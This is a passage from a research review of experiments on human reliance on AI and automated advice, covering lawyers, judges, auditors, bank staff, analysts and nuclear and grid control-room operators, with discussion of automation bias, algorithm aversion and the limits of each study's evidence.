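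### Why AI revisions made strong memos worse

In the last task, everyone revised their second memo with Gemini. Weak memos improved, but strong ones got worse, though often only slightly, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Schwarcz's explanation, which he calls speculation, is that tired students with only 20 minutes left deferred too much to the AI, which blurred precise wording and added repetition.

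Some or all of the pattern could be regression to the mean. Grading is never perfectly consistent, and the memos with the highest grades include some that the grader happened to favour. Suppose the average grade is 70 and a fifth of any memo's distance from the average is due to chance in grading. If the students handed in the same memos again, those that first got 90 would average 86 and those that first got 50 would average 54, so strong memos would seem to get worse and weak ones to improve. Every student used AI for the revision, so there was no unaided group from which to estimate the size of this effect.

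If the decline is real, over-reliance very likely explains part of it. Students could have rejected every suggestion and handed in their original memos, so a student whose memo got worse must have accepted harmful changes or made some independently. But strong students need not have deferred to Gemini more than weak ones did. Suppose Gemini suggests ten changes to every memo and every student accepts them all. In a weak memo, eight changes might help and two do harm, for a net gain of six. In a strong memo, which has less to fix, four might help and six do harm, for a net loss of two.

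It is harder to say whether this would count as automation bias. The students could compare the revision with their own draft, but doing so line by line takes time, and they had 20 minutes for the whole revision. Some of these errors might not qualify under the stricter definition, which excludes errors by people who had no reasonable chance to check.

Schwarcz says that o1-preview and Vincent also helped strong students in the earlier trial, so AI doesn't always make good work worse. The results may differ because students in the earlier trial could use AI throughout an assignment, whereas here they used it to change text they had already thought through. To find out, researchers could have some students revise without AI, regrade some unchanged memos, and record which of the AI's changes each student accepted. If independent lawyers also judged every suggested change, the share of harmful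 changes that students accepted would be a true over-reliance rate.

### Highlighting and summaries

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 students from nine US law schools read three legal complaints online and answer questions about them. They recorded how the students read as well as their answers. One group saw a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint. A second saw highlighting, with darker shading on words that had more influence on the AI's summary. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The AI was a commercial tool from Thomson Reuters, and two of the researchers came from the company.

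Students with only the highlighting finished in about 16 minutes on average, compared with 22 for those without AI, or about 30% less time. The summary alone made no difference to speed, and adding it to the highlighting made students slower than they were with highlighting alone. Accuracy on factual questions was between 85% and 88% in all four groups. The statistical test could rule out only differences larger than half a standard deviation, or about seven percentage points, so AI may still have reduced accuracy by a smaller amount.

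Nielsen and colleagues also tracked how far down each document the students scrolled. Students with AI were as likely to reach the end as those without it, and they wrote equally long explanations of their views on the case. The AI also didn't shift their opinions on whether the plaintiff should win. This is some evidence against complacency, although students can scroll to the end of a document without reading it carefully.

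The students never saw a bad summary, however. Two attorneys had rated the AI's summaries of 100 complaints, and the researchers chose only from the 58 that both considered ready to publish. Another nine had neither attorney's approval. If some of those nine misstated the facts, including them would have shown whether students repeated the mistakes or found the right answer in the complaint. The experiment shows that good highlighting can save time without an obvious drawback, but not how students would react to misleading advice.

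### Judges who saw risk information

Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarises an experiment in which Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2020) asked 340 sitting judges with sentencing experience to sentence a fictional defendant convicted of a drug offence. Each judge read one of four versions of the case, which described the defendant as either relatively poor or relatively affluent and either included or omitted an assessment of his risk of reoffending. The assessment was the same for the poor and affluent defendants. The table shows how likely judges were to send him to jail or prison.

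| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 |

The average of the two rates hardly moved, from 52.7% to 52.8%, apparently because the risk information pushed judges in opposite directions. Looking only at the average would have hidden this effect. Skeem and colleagues suggest that judges who weren't thinking about risk saw poverty as a partial excuse for the crime. The risk information may have led judges to see poverty as a reason to expect another crime.

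The sample was modest, at about 85 judges per version. Each of the two changes is only about twice its standard error, although the difference between them is nearly three times its standard error. The researchers deliberately chose a borderline case and warn that the effect is probably weaker in real courtrooms, where judges have much more information.

The experiment can't show whether judges relied on the risk assessment too much or too little, because there was no correct sentence to compare theirs with. It also can't show algorithm aversion, because it didn't compare an instrument's score with the same opinion from a probation officer. Such comparisons matter because judges respond to many kinds of information that should carry little weight. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, cites controlled experiments in which judges and jurors showed anchoring, where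 a starting figure influences later estimates. If a judge moves towards a machine's figure, a number from any other source might have had the same effect.

### Document review in litigation

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large company may have to search millions of emails. Lawyers often label some documents and use software to predict which others are relevant. They then read the documents the software ranks highest and set the rest aside. Document review resembles the experiments on pilots and radiologists more closely than drafting does, because reviewers make the same kind of decision thousands of times and can compare their answers with the software's.

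Software-assisted document review also provides feedback that most legal work lacks. Lawyers can estimate how many relevant documents the software missed by reading a random sample of those it discarded, which is called an elusion test. Suppose a review finds 72,000 relevant documents and discards 800,000. The lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find that 15, or 1%, are relevant. That suggests about 8,000 relevant documents were discarded, so the review found 72,000 out of 80,000, or 90%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between about 84% and 94%.

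An elusion test measures omission errors within days, before the other side or the court discovers them. Contract reviewers could do something similar by rereading a random selection of clauses that their software did not flag. The elusion test shows how much the whole process missed, but not whether a particular reviewer agrees with the software too readily.

The test can also suffer from the bias it should help detect. If the people who read the sample can see that the software marked every document irrelevant, they may accept some of its mistakes. Suppose the sample in the example contained 25 relevant documents and the readers accepted the software's label for ten of them. They would report 15 and conclude that the review had found 90% of the relevant documents, when the true figure was about 84%. Hiding the software's labels would remove this problem, though lawyers would still sometimes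 disagree about what is relevant.

None of the trials above tested how often reviewers follow a relevance prediction they can see. A law firm could find out by giving two groups of reviewers the same documents and showing the predictions to only one group. Comparing the groups' answers on documents where the software was wrong would show how many errors the predictions had caused. Outside researchers would find this difficult to arrange because, as Nielsen and colleagues point out, attorney–client privilege keeps them from seeing much of private lawyers' work.

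### Testing lawyers with planted mistakes

The most direct test would give practising lawyers or judges AI advice with errors planted in it. Such experiments appear to be rare, partly because of cost. Schwarcz says he would like to repeat his trials with experienced attorneys, but he would probably need at least 100 of them, and paying that many for three hours is difficult. He expects senior lawyers to get more out of AI than students do, because much of their job is judging whether other people's work is good enough. This is plausible, but they would still need feedback on the particular tool.

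A seeded-error experiment could use fewer lawyers, because each can judge many short pieces of advice. For instance, 25 lawyers could each check 40 AI summaries of contract clauses, eight of them wrong. Together they would have 200 chances to accept wrong advice and 800 to reject right advice, enough to estimate both error rates roughly. The 200 decisions would be less informative than decisions by 200 different lawyers, since one careless person could make many of the mistakes. The experiment would also need a comparison group without AI.

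## Controlled experiments with auditors, bank staff and managers

Experiments with practising auditors have found nearly the opposite of automation bias. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that a client had misstated its accounts. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when the same evidence came from a human specialist. This is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because only the source of the evidence differed.

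### A bank's loan losses

An earlier draft of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, reports an experiment with 170 audit seniors from the Big 4 accounting firms, who had about four years' experience on average. Each played the lead auditor of a fictional bank, Heartland National. Banks set aside an allowance for loans that borrowers may not repay, and a smaller allowance makes profits look higher. Heartland's allowance depended on the value of the commercial property that secured its loans. The auditors' firm had evidence that the bank had valued this property too highly, which would overstate its earnings by $28 million.

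The auditors read that this evidence came either from the firm's human valuation specialists or from an AI system called Amadeus. The case materials described both in the same words, as reasonably accurate and approved by the firm. The researchers also varied how the bank's managers had reached their own figures. Either loan officers and credit analysts had used their judgement, or managers had applied monthly property price index data in the same way to every loan. The table shows the average correction that auditors proposed.

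| How managers valued the property | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Staff judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |
| Market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |

An auditor who fully accepted the firm's evidence would propose a correction of about $28 million, and one who fully accepted the managers' figures would propose none. When the managers had used market data, auditors proposed 71% of the full correction if the firm's evidence came from specialists and 40% if it came from the AI system. When the managers had relied on staff judgement, the source of the firm's evidence made no statistically significant difference.

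The published paper describes the market data as relatively objective inputs, but their objectivity was limited because the managers had chosen which indices to use and left out the one that suited them least. Auditors rated the managers' evidence more highly when it rested on market data, whichever source contradicted it. But the higher rating led to significantly smaller corrections only when the AI system contradicted the evidence. A client that chooses its data carefully could therefore benefit when its auditor replaces specialists with AI.

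The role of objective inputs is the least certain part of the result. The researchers excluded 29 people who answered questions about the case incorrectly, 21 of them from the groups with the AI system. When these people were included, the managers' method no longer had a statistically significant effect on the gap between the two sources.

Estimates like this have no known correct answer, so it is also hard to say how large the correction should have been. The experiment can therefore show aversion but can't give an under-reliance rate. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, and an auditor might reasonably give a new system less weight than colleagues with a long record. Participants worried more about the AI system's expertise than about the specialists', and they thought its evidence was less likely to persuade the client, but neither concern statistically accounted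 for the result.

Caution about AI valuations can still be sensible. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) compared AI agents with 55 people who built valuation models from the same materials. The best agent scored 53, while the 12 senior analysts averaged 88 and all scored higher than the agent. Someone who knew this would have good reason to give that agent's valuation less weight than a senior analyst's.

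### How a firm describes its algorithm

*Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023) tested whether auditors treat all algorithms alike. Auditors reviewed a client's valuation of a patent and received a different valuation from their firm's software. Some read that the software was a learning algorithm, which adapts to new information, and others read that it was static. The researchers also gave the auditors economic information that made a key input to the valuation look more or less uncertain.

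When uncertainty was high, auditors proposed larger corrections if the evidence came from a learning algorithm rather than a static one. Higher uncertainty made them rely less on the static algorithm, but there was no sign that it made them rely less on the learning algorithm. In a second experiment, participants played accounting managers who valued a patent themselves and could revise their figure after seeing the algorithm's estimate. Their weight of advice, which measures how far they moved toward that estimate, showed the same preference for learning algorithms under high uncertainty. According to Gies Business' *Study* (2025), the researchers recruited these participants online as stand-ins for corporate managers and required them to have a business degree.

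The participants could have preferred an algorithm that follows fixed rules, because auditors have to document how they reached a judgement and fixed rules make that easier. Their preference for the learning algorithm was a response to a description, and such an algorithm isn't necessarily better when markets change suddenly, since it may have learned mostly from calm years. A firm that advertises its software's adaptability could increase auditors' reliance on it without making that reliance better calibrated. Both experiments compared algorithms with each other, so they don't show whether auditors would trust a learning algorithm as much as a human specialist.

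### Experienced auditors and new skills

In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) argue that some experienced auditors discount AI to protect their self-regard. Accounting firms now stress data and AI skills, so auditors who built their careers on other skills may take AI-based advice as a sign that their expertise is becoming obsolete.

Moone (2026), in *Study*, describes an experiment with highly experienced auditors, whom the researchers recruited through several major firms in the Netherlands. Participants largely ranked analytical thinking and problem solving among their strongest skills, and data analytics and IT among their weakest. Some then wrote about their strongest skills and others about their weakest. In what seemed to be a separate task, they next judged a client's discount rate, the rate that converts an asset's expected future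 income into a value today. In every version, a human valuation specialist pointed out that the client's rate was aggressive, and only the specialist's reliance on AI varied.

Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave the advice less weight when the specialist had relied heavily on AI, and they rated that specialist as less competent. Auditors who had written about their strengths did not discount the advice in this way. A second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their commute. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-reliant advice more weight than the neutral group did. This suggests that some auditors may be defensive about AI even when nobody has reminded them of their weaknesses.

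The specialist always gave good advice, so any increase in acceptance counted as an improvement. But writing about one's strengths might also make people more willing to accept bad advice. If the specialist were wrong in half the cases, researchers could tell whether the exercise makes auditors better at judging advice or just more likely to accept it.

Peecher and colleagues point out that auditors who discounted the AI's advice were accepting more of the client's aggressive estimate, so they were not being more careful. Distrust of a tool can look like professional scepticism while helping the company being audited.

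### Bank and human-resources staff choosing applicants

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. The 1,411 participants worked in Italy or Germany, 705 in banking and 706 in human resources.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had completed two tasks. In one, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, they borrowed 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back. Human-resources staff tried to hire applicants who had completed many sums, and bank staff tried to lend to those who had repaid a lot. Each staff member made 12 choices, each between two applicants, using the applicants' gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. One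 of the choices determined the staff member's pay, which averaged €4.40 for bank staff.

About a third of the participants had no AI. The others saw grades from either a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality, or a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told these participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

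Even when the AI most strongly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Random choices would match the AI's preference 50% of the time, so participants would reach 55% if they followed the AI in one choice out of ten and chose at random in the rest.

The cost of ignoring the AI was different in lending and hiring:

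| | Lending: units repaid per 100 lent | Hiring: correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Staff choices without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Staff choices with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Applicants the fair AI recommended | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Staff choices with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Applicants the generic AI recommended | 119.8 | 64.8 |

The average applicant repaid 108 units and completed 61 sums, so staff without AI did about as well as if they had chosen at random. Bank staff could have done better by following either AI. Human-resources staff lost little by ignoring the fair AI, whose recommended applicants were about average.

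These figures probably overstate both AIs' performance. According to the conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the researchers trained them on data from the same 528 applicants and kept no separate test set. The AIs' advantage would probably have been smaller with new applicants.

The conference paper attributes the low reliance to algorithm aversion, but no group received the same grades from a human adviser for comparison. Participants also received no feedback on whether the AI was right, and bank staff may have doubted that age or income could predict how generous someone would be in a game.

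The AIs influenced some choices. Without AI, participants tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI shifted choices towards men and against Italians. These results combine bank and human-resources staff. Bank staff without AI showed no discrimination by gender or nationality, although they gave more weight to income than human-resources staff did. A small influence can matter a great deal in lending if it shifts thousands of decisions in the same direction.

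The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants. Many put their employer's interests ahead of their own views on fairness, and some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One German finance worker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." A loan officer who thinks this way may count the bank's loss from a bad loan but not the harm to a wrongly refused applicant. By the checking rule, she would then have a reason to check for credit risk but little reason to check for discrimination.

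Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is, and one table in the report lists four of them as working in banking while another lists nine. People's accounts of their own reliance are also poor evidence of what they do. In the main experiment, bank staff reported relying on the AI less than human-resources staff did, but people who reported more reliance were not significantly more likely to follow its recommendations.

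### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include tools for assessing borrowers and job applicants. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks such as discrimination. Overseers must be able to disregard or override a system's output, and the article mentions the need to remain aware of automation bias. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules on high-risk systems start later.

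Participants in the Joint Research Centre experiment could override the AI, and did so in nearly half of even the clearest cases. The generic AI still made their choices more discriminatory. A warning about automation bias would probably have helped little, because participants already overrode the AI so often. They needed to disregard the grades for gender and nationality and use the others. The screen showed a separate grade for each characteristic, so they could see the evidence of discrimination.

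Guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Oversight in the experiment did not meet this definition, since participants neither chose better applicants than the AI nor prevented discrimination. Bank staff might do better with real credit files and results from past loans. Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and finance workers at a follow-up workshop wanted to compare the AI's past recommendations with actual outcomes.

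### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Some then consulted ChatGPT, and others talked to their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their original ones. Those who talked to peers became more conservative and more accurate.

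With nearly 300 participants, the experiment gives reasonable evidence that ChatGPT made people more optimistic about this share. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker, because everyone was forecasting the price of the same company. Suppose the share costs $100 and both groups first forecast $105. The ChatGPT users then raise their forecast to $110, while the others talk to peers and lower theirs to $102. With these same forecasts, the peer group would be more accurate if the price ended the month at $101, but the ChatGPT group would be more accurate if it ended at $112. To compare accuracy reliably, the researchers would need to test many companies over many months, including some in which prices rose sharply. Adding more managers wouldn't be enough.

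Language models seem to have been too optimistic about shares in general. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that models gave too much weight to recent performance when forecasting short-term returns, and that their forecasts were higher than both past and later returns. Changing the prompt did not easily remove the problem. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, adds that the models showed these biases despite having relevant knowledge of behavioural finance. Nvidia's price had risen enormously in the preceding years, so a model that extrapolates would tend to forecast further gains. Newer models may behave differently.

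The managers' mistake may not have been automation bias, because they had no way to check what the share price would be a month later. Their increased confidence is easier to criticise, since one chatbot's opinion is a poor reason to feel more certain about a single share.

### Financial analysts with more to read

There appear to be no randomised trials of AI advice with practising financial analysts. The closest substitute is *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), in which Xue, Zhang and Zhu studied the 2023 launch of an AI platform by the financial data company FactSet. They treated the launch as a natural experiment, a real event that lets researchers compare people it affected with people it didn't. With the platform, analysts' reports drew on 40% more distinct sources and covered 34% more topics, but the analysts' forecast errors rose by 59%.

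Xue and colleagues think the analysts had more information than they could combine. The reports contained a more balanced mix of good and bad news, which is harder to turn into a single number, especially for analysts with more demands on their attention. Machine-generated forecasts did not become significantly less accurate, which suggests that the information itself was still useful. The researchers also considered whether the AI had invented facts or analysts had passed on its text unreviewed, but AI-assisted reports remained as informative about companies as before.

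Other researchers have found improvements from AI, including in a study of Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT. Xue and colleagues suggest that the results differ because FactSet's platform gave analysts more information to process. If they are right, the problem was information overload rather than over-reliance. Analysts who adopted the platform may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their accuracy. *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, a preprint, found that moderate use of AI went with more accurate forecasts, but the benefit weakened with heavy use. That pattern could arise if analysts use AI most when a company is hard to forecast.

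### Unwelcome numbers and fluent text

The same auditor could rely too little on an AI valuation and too much on AI-written text, partly by choosing whichever option takes less work. If a valuation contradicts the client's figure, accepting it means proposing and justifying a correction, and perhaps arguing with the client. Rejecting it lets the audit proceed. If an AI-drafted memo explains why the client's figure is reasonable, accepting it takes almost no effort, while finding a mistake means going back to the original documents.

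Some experimental evidence supports the role of effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotating data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. But effort can't fully explain the auditors' behaviour. In the Heartland case, auditors proposed larger corrections when the evidence came from specialists than when it came from the AI system, even though a correction took the same work either way. Unfamiliarity with AI may explain some of that difference. Auditors may also see a valuation system as a threat to their expertise and a drafting tool as an assistant. None of these experiments gave the same auditors both kinds of output, so the explanation remains untested.

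Reviewers can also miss errors in fluent text because they don't look in the right places. *DeepFinance* (2026) tested AI agents on financial work and found that they often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. In a lending task, they used an incorrect earnings subtotal to work out how much debt a company could carry. In another task, they applied the rules of a drug royalty correctly to a forecast that omitted an entire sales channel. A reviewer who rechecked only the arithmetic would miss these errors. Reviewers can see when an AI valuation contradicts the client's figure, but they get no such warning when a memo repeats a wrong subtotal, unless the software shows a low confidence score beside it.

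Junior staff may be especially likely to miss an AI agent's errors. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, senior analysts had a pass rate of 89% on the parts of a valuation that required judgement and 93% on the mechanical parts. Junior analysts' pass rate was 27 percentage points lower on the judgement parts than on the mechanical ones, and the AI agents also did worse on judgement. A junior analyst who reviews an agent's valuation is therefore likely to be weakest on the same parts as the agent.

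## Simulator studies with control-room operators

Nuclear plants and power grids train their operators in simulators, where researchers can also stage emergencies that are too rare or dangerous to study at work. Most of these researchers have studied whether giving a machine more of a task makes people worse at coping when something fails, which is a broader question than whether people accept wrong advice. Experiments with students suggest that more automation has this effect. Licensed nuclear operators have not shown the same pattern, but the experiments with them are few and small.

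### What people gain and lose from more automation

The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine performs. For example, software might only display the current on a power line, or it might also predict that the line will overload within the hour. With more automation it would recommend rerouting some of the power, and with still more it would do the switching itself.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the lumberjack effect, a trade-off found in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments and named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. With a higher degree of automation, people perform better and have less work while the automation works. When it fails, they perform worse than they would with less automation, partly because they have lost track of what the system is doing.

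The benefits in the meta-analysis were clearer than the costs. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the automation and calculated how closely people's results followed that ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a failure and −0.29 for situation awareness. The researchers tested the two costs only for an effect in the predicted direction, and neither would have been statistically significant at the usual threshold in a test that allowed for either direction.

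The drawbacks of automation seemed most likely to appear when it selected actions as well as analysing information. If so, software that predicts an overload carries less risk than software that recommends how to prevent it. Much AI advice in control rooms is about which action to take.

The main measure of failure in the meta-analysis came from experiments in which the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. Operators in that situation usually know they have lost the aid, and may respond slowly because they lack practice, whereas operators who receive wrong advice have to notice that it is wrong. The trade-off is therefore only indirect evidence of automation bias.

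Another limitation is that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, as Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. These four tested airline pilots, air traffic controllers and two groups of military personnel, one of which did a task outside its expertise. More automation improved routine performance only for the pilots, and worsened it for the military group working outside its expertise. None of the four experiments recorded lower awareness or a worse response to failure, although some did not measure them.

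### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off with licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The crews carried out realistic procedures, either without software support or with one of three degrees of help from a program that guides operators through the steps. Eight crews worked in each condition, and they had to handle a valve that failed to close.

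*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning's slides on their reanalysis of four simulator studies, dates the experiment to 2002 and places it at the Halden Reactor Project's laboratory in Norway. The table compares the results with what the trade-off predicts.

| Measure | Predicted effect of more automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Better | Not measured |
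| Handling the fault | Worse | No clear effect |
| Workload | Lower | No clear effect |
| Awareness of the situation | Lower | Higher |
| Operators' own ratings of difficulty in carrying out the procedures | More difficulty | More difficulty |

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that evidence from simple tasks may not apply to complex work and advised designers to be cautious about relying on the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the trade-off.

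The most important objection from Wickens and colleagues is that the trade-off concerns what happens when the automation fails, but in this experiment the valve failed while the software kept working. Software that helps crews manage faults could reasonably be expected to help with this one. Wickens and colleagues would have wanted the software to become unavailable, suggest a wrong step, which could lead to a commission error, or fail to report a critical change in the pressure relief system, which could lead to an omission error. Since the software neither suggested a wrong step nor failed to report a critical change, the experiment provides little evidence about automation bias.

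The two sides also disagree about how to measure awareness. The questionnaire tested whether operators knew which readings mattered most at a given moment. Wickens and colleagues argue that someone can know a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. Knowing the current position matters more when advice is wrong, because the operator needs it to notice the contradiction. The difference in awareness was also right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the experiment only modestly supports the idea that automation improves awareness.

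The operators' own ratings did fit the trade-off, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight because the performance measures showed no matching effect. People can feel detached from a task and still do it well, so the ratings don't prove that performance suffered. But an experiment with eight crews could easily have missed a real decline.

Suppose crews take an average of 30 seconds longer to notice a fault with the most automated software than without it, and this difference has a standard deviation of 40 seconds across crews. An experiment with eight crews, each working in both conditions, would detect the delay less than half the time, while one with 20 crews would detect it almost nine times in ten. Jamieson and Skraaning respond in their slides that experiments with very similar methods at the same laboratory had found the expected effects, but those results don't show that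 the methods can detect smaller effects.

The best test of complacency is the first failure after a long period of reliable operation, and each crew can experience that only once. Staging more failures for each crew would produce more data, but a crew that has just seen the software fail will probably watch it more closely. If four of eight crews missed the first failure, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 16% to 84%.

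The realistic setting doesn't make up for such a small sample, and large student samples don't show how licensed crews behave. The two sets of results may be compatible. Losing an aid may make people perform somewhat worse, while experienced crews with working software can handle a plant fault without obvious difficulty.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to all five criticisms in the reply and kept their sceptical conclusion. They later proposed a broader classification of automation failures. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, would also include failures that arise among several people and machines. That is closer to how control rooms work, but a broader definition makes it even more important to say which failure an experiment tested, because a crew might handle a stuck valve well and still follow a wrong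 instruction.

### Other experiments on plant automation

The slides describe three more studies. In one from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the data for signs that crews had lost track of the plant's state, found 17 probable cases and asked process experts to examine them. They concluded that the predicted decline in performance did not occur.

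In a simulator experiment at the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on participants' workload, awareness or response to failures. One slide lists the participants as licensed operators, but another says they were mostly engineers. They worked alone rather than in crews and were free to ignore the software. The test statistics suggest that only about six people took part, so the lack of measurable harm is very weak evidence that there was none.

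For the remaining study, from 1998, experts had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classification by counting automatic actions and measuring how long they lasted, but found that they could justify almost any ranking. A nuclear plant has hundreds of automatic devices working at once, and operators step in for some of them. If researchers can't tell which of two real tasks is more automated, they can't use the trade-off to predict which is riskier.

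### Showing operators what the automation is doing

Supporters of the trade-off think better displays could reduce its drawbacks. NASA training slides propose transparency, which means letting people see what the automation is doing. This should help operators keep track of the system and respond better when the automation fails, without giving up its benefits. Under the checking rule described earlier, transparency should make a check take less effort and be more likely to find an error.

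Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested automation transparency in three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators. In the first two, new displays showed the activity of devices that usually work in the background, such as controllers, which regulate values like temperature and pressure, and interlocks, which block unsafe actions. The crews performed better with the displays.

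In the third experiment, software took control of the plant to carry out whole procedures, and separate displays showed what it was doing. The benefits did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson caution against assuming that transparency helps with software that acts as an agent.

One possible reason is that a procedure is harder to judge than a single device. An operator can see at a glance that a controller is holding the pressure too high. To judge a procedure, she has to know whether each step suits the state of the plant, and a display of the current step doesn't show that. However, the displays differed as well as the automation, so the third set of displays may simply have been less useful.

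The third experiment is the most relevant to AI agents, which also carry out long sequences of actions. But none of the three results is an over-reliance rate, so they don't show whether crews caught more of the automation's mistakes.

### Students as substitutes for operators

Licensed operators are hard to recruit, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried to establish when students can take their place. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, compared three groups from earlier NRC studies:

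| Participants | Number | Average age | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with no operating experience | 71 | 20 | Digital, with touchscreens |
| Expert operators | 18 | 46 | Digital, with touchscreens |
| Expert operators | 30 | 56 | Traditional control panels |

The NRC describes the professionals who used the traditional panels as formerly licensed operators. Participants in all three groups checked instruments, watched for changes and operated controls. On the digital simulator, students and experts rated their workload similarly and did not differ significantly on measures such as heart rate and brain activity. Lin and colleagues conclude that novices can stand in for expert operators in studies to identify problems in how people work with control-room equipment.

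That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The researchers simplified the simulator and the procedures so that students would experience about the same workload as experts. The similar ratings show that this adjustment worked reasonably well, but not that students and experts would do equally well in a full control room. With only 18 experts on the digital simulator, the comparison could also have missed moderate differences, and the experts' ratings were generally a little lower.

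Students and operators may experience similar workload in a task but respond differently to wrong advice. An operator knows what a healthy plant looks like and may recognise the error immediately. She may also trust the equipment too much because it has worked for twenty years. To justify using students in studies of automation bias, researchers would need to give both groups the same wrong advice and compare how often they accept it.

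In two more recent NRC experiments, participants acted as reactor operators in three-person crews. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2025) compared software that needs the operator's consent before it acts with software that acts unless the operator objects. The second arrangement, which is more automated, did not consistently reduce workload and increased it in some scenarios. Participants responded faster on some tasks. Their trust in the automation did not differ significantly between the two arrangements.

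People's general expectations of automation mattered more. Those who expected it to be perfect had a higher workload and more variable performance. The NRC researchers suggest that training could address these expectations, but the experiments did not test this.

### Experiments with AI recommendations

Three evaluations come closer to the case where a person receives AI advice and decides what to do. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) tested ACAT, a tool that suggests how to keep a power grid stable if equipment fails. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested a support system for a simulated chemical plant. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated GridOptions, a tool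 that a European grid operator already uses.

| Tool | Who took part | Task | Wrong advice planted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAT | One expert in power-grid operations | Seven simulated grid problems | No |
| Chemical plant support system | 48 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students | Three simulated faults | No |
| GridOptions | All eight senior operators in the tool's user group | Finding ways to prevent overloads | No |

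None of these evaluations included planted mistakes, so none gives an over-reliance rate, but they show some reasons why operators might ignore advice or stop looking for themselves.

### An expert who ignored the AI's advice

Grid operators constantly check what would happen if they lost any one line, transformer or generator. ACAT is a tool that uses a neural network to recommend a series of actions to prevent the resulting problem. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested it in a replica control room. Their single participant worked through seven problems, each with and without the tool, and had a manual of operating procedures available both times.

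He often ignored ACAT. He was slower with it on four of the seven problems, and said that interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem himself. One reason was that ACAT identified parts of the grid by number, while operators know them by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could judge it. ACAT also too often recommended cutting off some customers' electricity. Operators treat this as a last resort, and he solved every problem without cutting anyone off.

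The participant may still have underestimated the tool. On a problem caused by the loss of a transformer, the researchers scored how much he changed the grid to fix it, and lower scores were better. He scored 182 with ACAT, compared with 369 and 285 in two attempts without it. Wenskovitch and colleagues think ACAT helped him even though his trust in it remained low.

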